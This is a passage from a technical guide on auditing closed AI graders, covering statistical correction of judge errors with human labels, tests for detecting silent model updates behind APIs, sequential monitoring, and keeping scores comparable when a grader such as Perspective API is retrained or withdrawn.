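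Reusing a grader's error rates for a different model is also risky. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions. The sum of sensitivity and specificity, minus 1, was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers but 0.09 for Gemma 3's. One comparison in these tests used a single set of error rates for both models and gave a confident but wrong result about which was more accurate. If the refund company replaces its agent, the auditor should measure the grader's error rates again, even if the grader hasn't changed.

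### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that combines many machine predictions with a few human labels, without assuming that the machine is accurate. The auditor takes the share of all items that the grader failed and subtracts the amount by which the grader's failure rate exceeds the human rate in a random sample that humans also labelled.

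Suppose the grader fails 12% of 10,000 transcripts, and people label another 500 chosen at random. The grader fails 58 of the 500 and people fail 45, so the grader's rate is 2.6 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from 12% gives an estimate of 9.4% for the share of transcripts that people would fail.

A later version multiplies the grader's contribution by a weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even with a biased grader, and that a good choice reduces the variance. In this example, the best weight is about 0.57. Applying the published variance formulas to a true rate of 9.3% gives these margins:

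| Method, with 500 randomly chosen human labels | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±2.5 |
| Correction formula | ±2.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | ±1.9 |

Here the correction formula does worse than ignoring the grader. With the best weight, the 500 labels are as informative as about 880 labels without the grader. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the correction formula in large samples.

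The correction formula is still useful when the labelled items aren't a random sample of the graded ones. For example, an auditor might have an old labelled set in which half the transcripts break the rules. Lee and colleagues show that the formula can remain unbiased in this case if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both sets, while prediction-powered inference can become biased.

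With ordinary confidence intervals, the auditor also has to decide in advance how many labels to collect, because stopping as soon as the result looks convincing makes the intervals unreliable. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers intervals that remain valid whenever the auditor stops, and uses the grader's verdicts to choose which items people check. Most other versions assume a fixed sampling plan, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

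### When experts disagree

All these corrections treat the human label as the truth, which is hard to defend when experts disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied such a case by asking ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by a model. Four researchers independently scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. *TASTE* used the scores to work out which of two proposals each researcher preferred.

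Before discussion, researchers in different pairs agreed on 53% of preferences, barely more than chance. Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only for judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept comparisons where that researcher's scores differed by at least two points out of five, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 comparisons, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

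That estimate may compare one person's score for one proposal with a different person's score for the other. Counting only cases where another researcher had scored both proposals gives 83%, but covers just 50 of the 92 pairs.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the chosen researcher's preference 60% of the time, while the other models were close to chance. Each model's margin of error was about 10 percentage points. For pairs where a researcher had a clear preference, the results suggest that the models judged the proposals less well than the researchers did. They provide little evidence about the harder choices that the filters removed.

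Better instructions could resolve only some of the disagreements. According to Baig and colleagues, a researcher had misread the proposal in 17% of cases and didn't know of relevant earlier work in 9%. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and in 21% they weighed qualities such as importance and novelty differently. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that the researchers seemed to have only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. More time might have reduced the misreadings, but probably not the differences in how researchers weighed those qualities.

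Human disagreement limits how often even a perfect grader could match human labels. Suppose each pair has a right answer and two equally skilled experts make independent mistakes. If they agree 77% of the time, each must be right about 87% of the time, which is also how often a perfect grader would match one expert's labels. At 53% agreement, a perfect grader would match only about 62% of the labels, and the auditor would struggle to distinguish it from a mediocre one.

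For the refund company, the auditor should have two people independently label the same transcripts. The auditor should then publish the two people's agreement with each other and the grader's agreement with each of them. Where the two people disagree because the refund policy is unclear, the company needs to clarify the policy before anyone can say the grader got those transcripts wrong.

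## Detecting that the model behind the interface has changed

Human labels show how often a grader was wrong when it graded the labeled items. If the provider later changes the grader, those error rates may no longer apply, and the interface may give no sign of the change. An auditor can check for a change by testing whether today's outputs come from the same distribution as an earlier baseline.

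A distribution here means all the replies a grader could give to a request, with the probability of each. The auditor can't see it but can sample it by sending the request many times. The null hypothesis is that the distribution is the same as before for every request in the test. Many methods check this with a permutation test. The auditor measures how much the old and new replies differ, then mixes them together and repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, measuring the difference each time. If 12 of 1,000 random splits differ at least as much as the real groups, the p-value is 0.012.

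A grader's replies to identical requests vary even when the model has not changed, so comparing single replies would not work as a test for change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave inconsistent answers 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other.

### What can change under one name

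*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) separates changes to the model from changes to the system around it. A provider can change the weights by training the model further, or compress them by storing each number less precisely. It can also change the hidden instructions, the safety filters, the rules that route requests or the software that runs the model.

The system behind a model's name can change over time or differ between services. The name deepseek-chat covered ten documented releases in 19 months. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports that Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October 2026. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own interface doesn't. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) recounts three incidents in 2025 in which altered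 hidden instructions reached users of Grok on X. It also describes faults in Anthropic's serving systems that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their worst and went unnoticed for weeks.

Outsiders can't tell from providers' records whether the model is the same. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found none that let an outsider verify that the model answering a request is the one described in its safety report. OpenAI's system fingerprint, now deprecated, varied too much to signal a change of model. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same request to six model names over two months and collected 69,600 fingerprints. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different values. The dated GPT-4.1 snapshot returned 163, and the most common of these appeared in 8.4% of replies.

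### Comparing samples of output

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treated several kinds of audit as the single problem of deciding whether two sets of replies come from the same distribution. An auditor needs only the text of the replies, so the method works with any language-model grader that accepts the auditor's prompts.

A recent version keeps the cost down by asking for very short replies. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks a model to pick from a fixed set of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Each model picks some options more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. The baseline contains 1,000 replies to each of five prompts, and each later test collects 50 more per prompt, or 250 requests in all.

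Suppose a grader picked the number 7 in 620 of 1,000 baseline replies (62%) but in only 21 of 50 replies today (42%). A chi-squared test, which compares the counts with those expected if nothing had changed, gives a p-value of about 0.005. The method runs this test on each of the five prompts and combines the p-values, giving the most weight to the smallest, so it can detect a change that shows clearly on only one prompt.

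Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, including closed ones from the GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 families. On four of these models, the method reached the right decision more than 99.5% of the time on average, at an estimated cost of $0.003 to $0.048 per test, plus at most $0.96 for the baseline.

The method is designed to catch resellers who substitute a different model, so it compares each reseller's replies with those from a trusted source. An auditor tracking one grader would instead use the grader's own earlier replies as the baseline. The method's high success rate comes from telling different models apart, so it doesn't show how well the method would detect a small update to one model.

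A fixed scoring service such as Perspective API can't be prompted to pick a number, but it returns a finely graded score for every text. The auditor can resend the same texts and use a permutation test to compare the new scores with the earlier ones.

### Tracking the log probabilities of one token

When an interface returns log probabilities, the auditor can see small shifts in the model's token probabilities even when its output text hasn't changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and ask for one token. The interface returns that token with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates, usually 5 to 20 of them.

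Log probabilities fluctuate between identical requests, so the auditor collects several replies from each period and averages each candidate token's log probability. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the auditor uses the lowest value on that list, since the true value can't be higher. The test statistic is the absolute difference between the two periods' averages, averaged over all tokens, and a permutation test turns it into a p-value.

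To test how sensitive each method is to changes in a model, the researchers made 290 altered copies of five models whose weights anyone can download. They trained some copies further (fine-tuning) and altered others by removing weights or adding random noise. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of changed from unchanged models, log-probability tracking scored 0.915. Model Equality Testing, an earlier method used to compare longer text replies, scored 0.670, and comparing answers to 100 algebra questions scored 0.878.

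The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. It also reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas the text comparison only worked once half were removed. All the methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources and altered the weights far less. The models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, so the sensitivity might differ for a large commercial grader.

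At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the text comparison and $332 for the algebra questions.

Few of the newest closed graders return log probabilities. In 2025 the researchers got them from 164 of the 710 interfaces they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers. These included every available xAI model and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, but the paper mentions no Anthropic model among them. Of the closed models covered earlier, Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned log probabilities when developers checked, but GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and the newer Gemini models don't. Several GPT-4.1 snapshots will soon be unavailable. An auditor should send a trial request before planning a study around log probabilities.

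### Using near-ties to detect small changes

Chauvin and colleagues (2026) look for small model changes without using log probabilities. At temperature zero, a slight change in the weights has no visible effect if one first token is clearly the most likely. If two tokens are almost tied, however, the server noise described earlier makes both appear over repeated requests. A slight change in the weights is then enough to break the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. The researchers call prompts with such ties border inputs.

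The auditor finds border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one reply. They then record 50 replies to each of five border inputs as the baseline. Each later test needs only three replies per input, or 15 requests in total. If the model has changed, the old border inputs may no longer produce ties, so the auditor may have to find new ones.

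The border-input method scored 0.9 on altered copies of nine open-weight models. Hourly tests would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best alternative that used only text scored 0.61 at about the same cost and needed $67 to reach 0.88. On models altered by a single step of fine-tuning, the border-input method scored 0.87.

The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of the 131 inexpensive interfaces they searched. Some of the newest closed graders will be harder to test. GPT-6 Astra accepts no temperature setting, and when a model's reasoning is hidden, so is the first token it writes, which made the method fail on two interfaces.

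### Checking against a local copy

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) compares the model behind an interface with an authentic copy on the auditor's own computer.

The auditor sends each of 100 ordinary user prompts to the interface once and to the local copy 100 times. The local copy then scores every reply by where each token falls in its own ranking of likely next tokens. For each prompt, the auditor notes where the interface's score ranks among the 100 local ones. If the models are the same, the interface's score is as likely to rank 5th as 50th, so the 100 ranks should spread evenly. A standard test of uniformity checks whether they do. Because the prompts look like normal traffic and each goes to the interface only once, the provider would find it hard to recognise the test.

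Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that replaced between 0% and 100% of their replies with an altered model's. Averaged over those percentages, the test detected hidden instructions to ignore safety rules 86% to 90% of the time and strong compression, to 4 bits per weight, 39% to 64% of the time. It detected milder 8-bit compression only 5% to 13% of the time, little better than the 5% false-alarm rate.

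This test scores each new reply using the original model's probabilities, so it requires a local copy of that model, and saved replies are not enough. An outsider can use it on a grader built on an open-weight model such as Llama or Qwen, but not on one built on GPT-6 or Claude.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Reported cost | Main limit for closed graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking from fixed options (Miao and colleagues) | Text replies | $0.003 to $0.048 per test | Unknown sensitivity to small updates |
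| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities for one token | $0.14 a year, hourly | Few new models return them |
| Border inputs | Text replies at the lowest temperature | $2.20 a year, hourly | Hidden reasoning and fixed temperature |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text replies and an authentic local copy | 100 paid requests and 10,000 local replies per test | No local copy exists |

### What live monitoring has found

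In the 2025 log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial interfaces every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them, or just under one per interface per year. Thirty-four of these affected open-weight models. OpenAI's 19 interfaces showed none, but the researchers suspected a change in GPT-4o on Azure and another in xAI's Grok 4.

These changes are only suspected, because nobody outside the providers knows what happened. The researchers wrote to four companies about earlier cases. Two didn't reply, and two declined to give details, although one of those, Nebius, said it regularly made changes. The alarm threshold was very high, so smaller changes could have gone unreported.

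The border-input study found eight lasting changes on 53 inexpensive interfaces in 23 days. The public change log of Together AI, a hosting company, confirmed one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company began sending requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

The company that hosts a model can matter as much as the model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which sends 800 short requests to an interface every few hours and compares the replies with a baseline. In November 2025 it detected no changes in Kimi K2 on the maker's service, but it raised an alarm on almost every check of the same model at the hosting company DeepInfra. Another host, Parasail, confirmed that an alarm in December coincided with a switch of hardware after a machine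 failed.

There is less evidence about dated snapshots of closed models. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a GPT-4o snapshot from August 2024 to evaluate AI agents. Its main measure of the evaluator's influence averaged 1.18 across eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, but it has no independent evidence of one. The difference is far too large to be chance, but a fault in the study's software could also produce eight zeros.

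### False alarms from repeated tests

Suppose an auditor tests a grader every day and treats any p-value below 0.05 as a change. If nothing changes and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Hourly tests of 189 unchanged interfaces at the same threshold would produce about 227 false alarms a day.

The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. Dividing 0.05 by the month's 30 tests gives 0.0017, which keeps the chance of any false alarm over the month to at most 5%. For a year of daily tests, the threshold is 0.00014, and a permutation test needs at least 7,300 random splits to produce a p-value that small. The auditor also has to fix the number of tests in advance, and a small but lasting change may never produce a p-value below the threshold.

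A sequential test solves both problems by accumulating evidence. One way is to convert each day's p-value into an e-value, a number that averages no more than 1 when nothing has changed. A valid conversion is:

e = 1 / (2√p)

The auditor multiplies the e-values together as they arrive. If nothing has changed, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor checks it and whenever they stop. Suppose four days give p-values of 0.30, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.03. The e-values are about 0.91, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.9, and their product is 23, so the auditor declares a change on the fourth day. None of those p-values would have met the stricter threshold of 0.0017.

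Stability Monitor accumulates e-values in roughly this way. In controlled trials, Leshin and colleagues changed a model's family, version, serving software or compression, and the monitor detected each change at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

A long period without a change can slow detection, because the product shrinks while the model stays the same. After 100 such days it would typically be a few billionths. A change that produced a p-value of 0.0001 every day would then take about six days to detect instead of one. To avoid this, the auditor can reset the product to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This makes an eventual false alarm certain, but with a threshold of 365 the average wait for one is at least 365 daily tests. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this trade-off between false alarms and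 delay as the central problem of monitoring.

These guarantees can fail if every test reuses the same baseline replies, since an unusual baseline would push all the results in the same direction. The auditor can collect a larger baseline and use a fresh part of it for each test. Ordinary daily variation can also look like a new model, for example if the baseline comes from one quiet afternoon and the test runs on a busy Monday. The baseline should therefore cover several days, and the auditor should first check how often the method raises an alarm when it compares those days with one another.

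### From a changed model to changed verdicts

An alarm shows that something affecting the output has changed, but the grader's verdicts may be the same. In one test by Zhu and colleagues, a rival method flagged a hosted Mistral model in every trial because the interface left out a space at the start of each reply. When the researchers restored the space, the method flagged the model in 21% of trials. The missing space would hardly matter to a company that reads only "pass" or "fail".

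Verdicts can also change without a test detecting it. A test that sends only the letter "x" could miss a change to a safety filter for hateful posts, because "x" is unlikely to trigger that filter. Even a test of verdicts can miss a change if it covers too little. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one component of a model's bias halved under a pinned model name while a closely related component stayed the same. The model had also gone from reasoning before 59% of its replies to reasoning before all of them.

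To show that verdicts have changed, the auditor has to resend the anchor set with the same rubric and check whether more verdicts differ than the noise floor would explain. Regrading 200 refund transcripts would cost about $15 at the GPT-6 Astra price used earlier. The auditor could therefore run a cheap change test every day and regrade the anchor set after each alarm, and also once a month in case the daily test misses a change.

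Facchini ran this kind of comparison on a dated GPT-4.1 snapshot. In September 2025 and again in September 2026, the model decided how much to invest in the same startup, with founders who differed only in name and university. Both rounds used identical prompts, with 5,400 requests each. Taken together, the effects of the founders' gender, origin and university differed between the rounds (p = 0.005). The extra money for founders from elite universities shrank by about a fifth, but no single effect, including this one, passed the study's stricter test, which allowed for differences between names and corrected for testing nine effects.

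The result is evidence that the model's pattern of decisions changed, but not that it became fairer to graduates of ordinary universities. It also can't show whether OpenAI changed the weights or only the way it served them. The 2025 records didn't include the model name that the interface returned, so Facchini relied on the saved code to establish which model had answered.

A test that finds no difference doesn't prove that the verdicts stayed the same. For that, the auditor needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out a change larger than some chosen size. Facchini could rule out a change of 0.2 standard deviations for five of the nine effects, but couldn't rule out a change of 0.1 for any of them.

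## Keeping scores comparable when a grader is retrained or withdrawn

When a grader's verdicts change, scores from before and after the change are no longer comparable. If the provider withdraws the grader, nobody can use it to regrade anything. Users of Perspective API have dealt with changing verdicts for years and will soon lose the service. The effects are unusually well documented because so many researchers relied on it.

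### Perspective API

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered Perspective API for free since 2017. The New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) identified 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers tested it as a classifier in 83 of them, and used it to evaluate language models in 61, measure online discussion in 50 and filter training data in 29. The other 18 were critiques. In some projects the API both supplied the training labels and graded the resulting models, so a model that had learned the API's mistakes would score well.

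Jigsaw retrained the model without giving customers version numbers or a change log. It announced some updates in an online group but warned that it could not announce them all.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how scores had changed on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings for testing whether language models produce toxic text. The set's creators had scored the openings by September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in February 2023, the number of openings scoring above 0.5, the usual cut-off for "toxic", had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper calls this a 49% drop, but its own counts give 46%.

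Many of the old scores were plainly wrong. In 2020 the API gave a toxicity score of 0.87 to an opening about an Indonesian football club and 0.84 to one about arthropods. In 2023 it gave them 0.01 and 0.11. Retraining had probably improved the API, but it made old and new results incomparable. A laboratory that tested one model in 2020 and its successor in 2023 could have reported a fall in toxicity that came entirely from the grader.

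Public rankings had the same problem. HELM, a benchmark that compares language models, scored each model's output when it added the model. In April 2023, when HELM was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved output of all 37 models. The share of output rated toxic changed for only 13 models, but 24 changed rank, because a model's rank also depends on other models' scores. Ranked from least to most toxic, OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd.

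### What the archive can replace

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the API's last day and says demand for a stand-alone tool has fallen. Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration. It stopped taking access requests in February 2026, so only people who already had access can still collect scores.

Hartmann and colleagues scored 77 public datasets between May and August 2026 and released the scores for all 5.9 million texts. Each record contains an identifier, six scores, the language and the time of the request, but not the text. Researchers have to find the text in the original dataset, and some social media posts may no longer be available. The API doesn't report a model version, so the time of the request is the only clue to which version produced a score.

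A researcher who builds a replacement for Perspective API can score the archived texts and see where the results differ from the API's mid-2026 scores. The archive includes RealToxicityPrompts, so anyone can now compare that dataset's scores from 2020, 2023 and 2026. It also contains two German datasets twice, because Hartmann and colleagues scored separate public copies. Those roughly 13,000 repeated texts allow a small check of the noise in the API's scores.

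The archive has no scores for comments written in 2027 or for controlled pairs that nobody thought to test in time. It can't be used to recover the scores that earlier versions would have given, or to find out why the API flagged one dialect more often than another. It may also be a poor guide for a particular forum, because a single English dataset supplies about a third of the records. Hartmann and colleagues recommend it only for historical comparison, and have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and the instructions it gave the people who labelled its training data.

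None of the replacements considered has both a fixed version and a clear statement of what it measures. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw published and covers seven languages, while Perspective API covers 18. Deployers reach OpenAI's moderation model through an alias, so the model can also change while the name stays the same.

### Why a newer version may not be better

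Providers usually recommend a newer model to replace a withdrawn grader. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026), Yang, Hou and Yang tested whether a newer model's verdicts can be treated as corrections of the old ones. They compared four sizes of Qwen3 model and four successive releases from the Chinese company MiniMax on sets of judgements with known labels.

Only two of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models showed a significant gain after Holm correction, both between the smallest Qwen model and the next. Accuracy differed by at most 2.2 percentage points between consecutive MiniMax releases, and none of those differences was significant even before correction. The tests could have missed small gains, so the releases weren't necessarily equal. But the newest release, M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, a rate at least as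 high as that of any of the three earlier releases.

Average accuracy can also hide the kind of change that matters most to a deployer. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, separate three kinds. An update can shift every score up or down, which an adjustment can repair. It can put the items in a different order, in which case the deployer has to rescore them. Or it can stop the grader from telling items apart, and then the deployer shouldn't use it. They tested three updates on proposals for machine-learning research:

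| Update | Average shift, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed | Excess over repeat runs of one version | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points | Severity |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 harsher, within the margin of error | 39% | 35 points | Order |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points | Loss of distinctions |

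Gemma's average score barely changed, but the new version was harsher on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its written reasons were still specific to each proposal, so a deployer who read only the reasons would have missed the problem. The same update did not make Mistral's scores for code reviews nearly identical, which is a good reason to test a replacement on the deployer's own material.

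### How much warning providers give

The auditor can compare two versions directly only while both are running, so the notice period limits the time available for the comparison. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models (*Model deprecations*). Google Cloud announces a stable model's retirement date after the next stable version comes out.

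| Provider | Stated notice | Recent or typical case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews | GPT-5: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown on 11 December |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice on 30 September 2026, retirement on 30 November |
| Google Cloud | A date announced after the next stable version is out | New access stops one month before retirement |

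Providers can give less notice than their promises suggest. OpenAI announced the January shutdown of its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots only three months ahead, on 14 October 2026, and gave no reason for the shorter period. Under Google Cloud's rule, an outside auditor who learns of a retirement late may find the old model already closed to new users.

The replacement that a provider recommends for a model it is withdrawing can change during the notice period. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Clarification needed*, a user quoted OpenAI's advice to move from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. OpenAI now recommends GPT-6.1 Sol. An auditor who compared GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 as soon as the notice appeared would have to repeat the comparison with GPT-6.1 Sol.

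Settings can change too. A deployer could run Claude Sonnet 4.5 at temperature zero, but Anthropic's interface rejects that setting for the recommended replacement, Sonnet 5.5. The auditor would have to measure the noise floor again, and couldn't tell how much of any shift in scores came from the new weights rather than the new setting.

Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires models, researchers lose ones they need for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models available again, but for now that doesn't help anyone who needs one. Amazon's platform and part of Google's set their own retirement dates for Anthropic's models, so a model retired on one service may still run on another. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity that keeps a model running past its shutdown date.

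### Building the anchor set

The auditor should build the anchor set before any notice arrives. For the refund company, it could contain 200 transcripts from the company's own records, 100 that break the rules and 100 that don't, with about half of each group borderline. Two people would read each transcript before the auditor includes it. The obvious cases show whether the grader still works at all, and the borderline ones are included because their verdicts change first when the grader becomes stricter or more lenient.

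If the grader gives numerical scores, the anchors should cover the whole scale. Zhang and Yang first tried to convert old Gemma scores to new ones with a line fitted to 24 anchors. The old version had scored all the anchors within a two-point range, which was too little variation to fit the slope reliably, and the converted average was further from the truth than the unconverted one.

The grader rescores the set monthly and after any alarm, and each time the auditor saves the prompt, settings and raw replies. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a similar routine for public benchmarks, rescoring a control set whenever a new model joins and rescoring all the earlier models if the control set's scores have changed. Even a small set can detect a large shift, as Sunkavalli's 20-essay monitor did for four of five updates.

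An anchor set is better for detecting a shift than for measuring its size, because its mix of items is artificial. Zhang and Yang found GPT-5.5 harsher than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 anchors, but by 0.73 on ordinary proposals. For Gemma, the anchors overstated the shift, giving 0.30 where ordinary proposals gave 0.11. To measure the shift in a published figure, the auditor also needs a random sample of ordinary items.

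### Running the two versions side by side

Suppose the refund company's provider announces a replacement for the grader. The old version has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and the new one has 0.65 and 0.98. In a month when 9.3% of 10,000 transcripts break the rules, the two versions would give these results:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking transcripts that fail | 744 | 605 |
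| Acceptable transcripts that fail | 454 | 181 |
| Reported fail rate | 12.0% | 7.9% |
| Rule-breaking transcripts that pass | 186 | 325 |

If the company switched graders without comparing the old and new ones, its reported fail rate would drop by a third even though its agents behaved as before. The number of violations that no reviewer reads would rise by three quarters.

Fails on the anchor set would drop from about 85 to about 67, which would alert the auditor to a shift. To measure it, the auditor picks 1,000 of the month's transcripts at random and sends each to both versions with the same prompt, at nearly the same time. This would cost about $150 if both versions charged the GPT-6 Astra price used earlier. If the versions make their mistakes independently, about 49 transcripts would fail under both, about 71 under the old version alone, and about 30 under the new version alone. The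 estimated drop in the fail rate is therefore 4.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

Human labels allow a better comparison, because the correction formula turns both 12.0% and 7.9% back into 9.3%. But the anchor set has too few acceptable transcripts for this comparison. Out of 100 acceptable transcripts, the old version would wrongly fail about five and the new one about two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The auditor would need about 590 acceptable transcripts to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement in specificity.

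If a service closes without a successor, its users should follow the same procedure with a different provider's grader. A forum that removes comments scoring above 0.8 on Perspective API could score a random sample of its own comments with both services before 31 December. It could then choose a cut-off on the new service that removes the same share of comments, though it would still remove different ones. Before the forum settles on a cut-off, people should label some of the comments that would be removed under one service but not the other.

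### Converting or rescoring old results

The simplest conversion adds the measured shift to every later figure. For the refund company, that means adding 4.1 points to the new version's fail rate. This works only while conduct stays about the same. If 15% of transcripts broke the rules, the old version would report 16.3% and the new one 11.5%, a gap of 4.8 points. An auditor who knows both versions' error rates can use a line instead:

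old-version rate = 2.6 percentage points + 1.19 × new-version rate

The line gives the right answer at either level of conduct, as long as the error rates themselves don't change.

Neither method recovers individual verdicts. In the side-by-side sample, the versions disagreed on 101 transcripts even though their totals differed by only 41. Zhang and Yang fitted straight-line conversions to the Qwen and Gemma scores, but these explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. Conversion did better at a cut-off, where it reduced the share of proposals that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 put on different sides from 33% to 19%. A 19% disagreement would still be far too high for a school that decides who passes.

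Rescoring is therefore better when a verdict affects a particular person or the order of the items matters. It is also an affordable way to track a trend. If the company kept its transcripts, the new version could grade a random 1,000 from each of the past twelve months for about $900, putting the whole year on one scale. But the company may have had to delete old transcripts for privacy reasons, and rescoring doesn't show which version is right.

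When a grader is retrained or withdrawn, the auditor should mark the break in any published series of scores. On a chart, the old version's line stops and the new version's starts, with both figures shown for the month they overlapped. A note gives the two model names, the date of the switch and the size of the overlap sample. Converted figures need their own label, because a reader who sees one unbroken line will assume one grader produced it.

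### An open-weight grader as a second instrument

No one can withdraw an open-weight grader once the auditor has downloaded it, so the auditor can rescore the same texts years later and get the same results, apart from small variations caused by hardware and server load. Open-weight graders also have an advantage for judging harmful text. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found graders behind content-filtered interfaces unsuitable for this because the services refused or blocked requests.

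Accuracy is the main objection to using an open-weight grader. In the July comparison, Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3 32B judged 67.8% of cases correctly on LLMBar, a deliberately difficult test, while the best grader they tried got 90.0%. The gap was much smaller on ordinary chatbot comparisons, 68.8% against 74.2%. Qwen3 dates from 2025, so newer open-weight models may do better.

Other evidence is more favourable but less informative about accuracy. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a study of ways to describe a model's internal activity in words, chose Qwen3 32B as its grader partly because closed graders are harder to reproduce. Qwen's scores correlated at 0.88 with those of GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI will shut down in January, but two graders that agree could both be wrong in the same way. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) notes that the best-known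 studies of AI graders don't establish that smaller local models judge as reliably.

For tracking change, however, it matters more that the second grader stays the same than that it is accurate. Suppose the refund company also runs an open-weight grader with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90. It is clearly worse than the closed one, and reports a fail rate of 14.7% when the true rate is 9.3%. One month the closed grader's fail rate falls from 12.0% to 7.9%. If the agents had improved that much, the true rate would now be 3.8% and the open-weight grader would report 11.9%. If it still reports about 14.7%, the closed grader has probably changed. With 2,000 transcripts a month, the margin of error on the open-weight grader's change is about 2.1 points, which is just small enough to distinguish the two explanations.

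The comparison can mislead if the company replaces its agent, because the new agent's writing could confuse one grader and not the other. Frozen graders also become less accurate as language changes. Hartmann and colleagues accept that Jigsaw had good reason to retrain its model, since people keep inventing slurs and coded language. A toxicity grader frozen in 2026 will miss more of these terms each year, so the auditor periodically needs fresh human labels to measure how many it misses.

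## What queries alone cannot show

An auditor can measure a closed grader's noise, bias, errors and drift, but only on the requests the auditor sent. These measurements don't show how the whole pipeline treats people, how the grader handles untested texts, whether the provider treated the auditor like any other customer, or why a bias exists.

### The interface is not the pipeline

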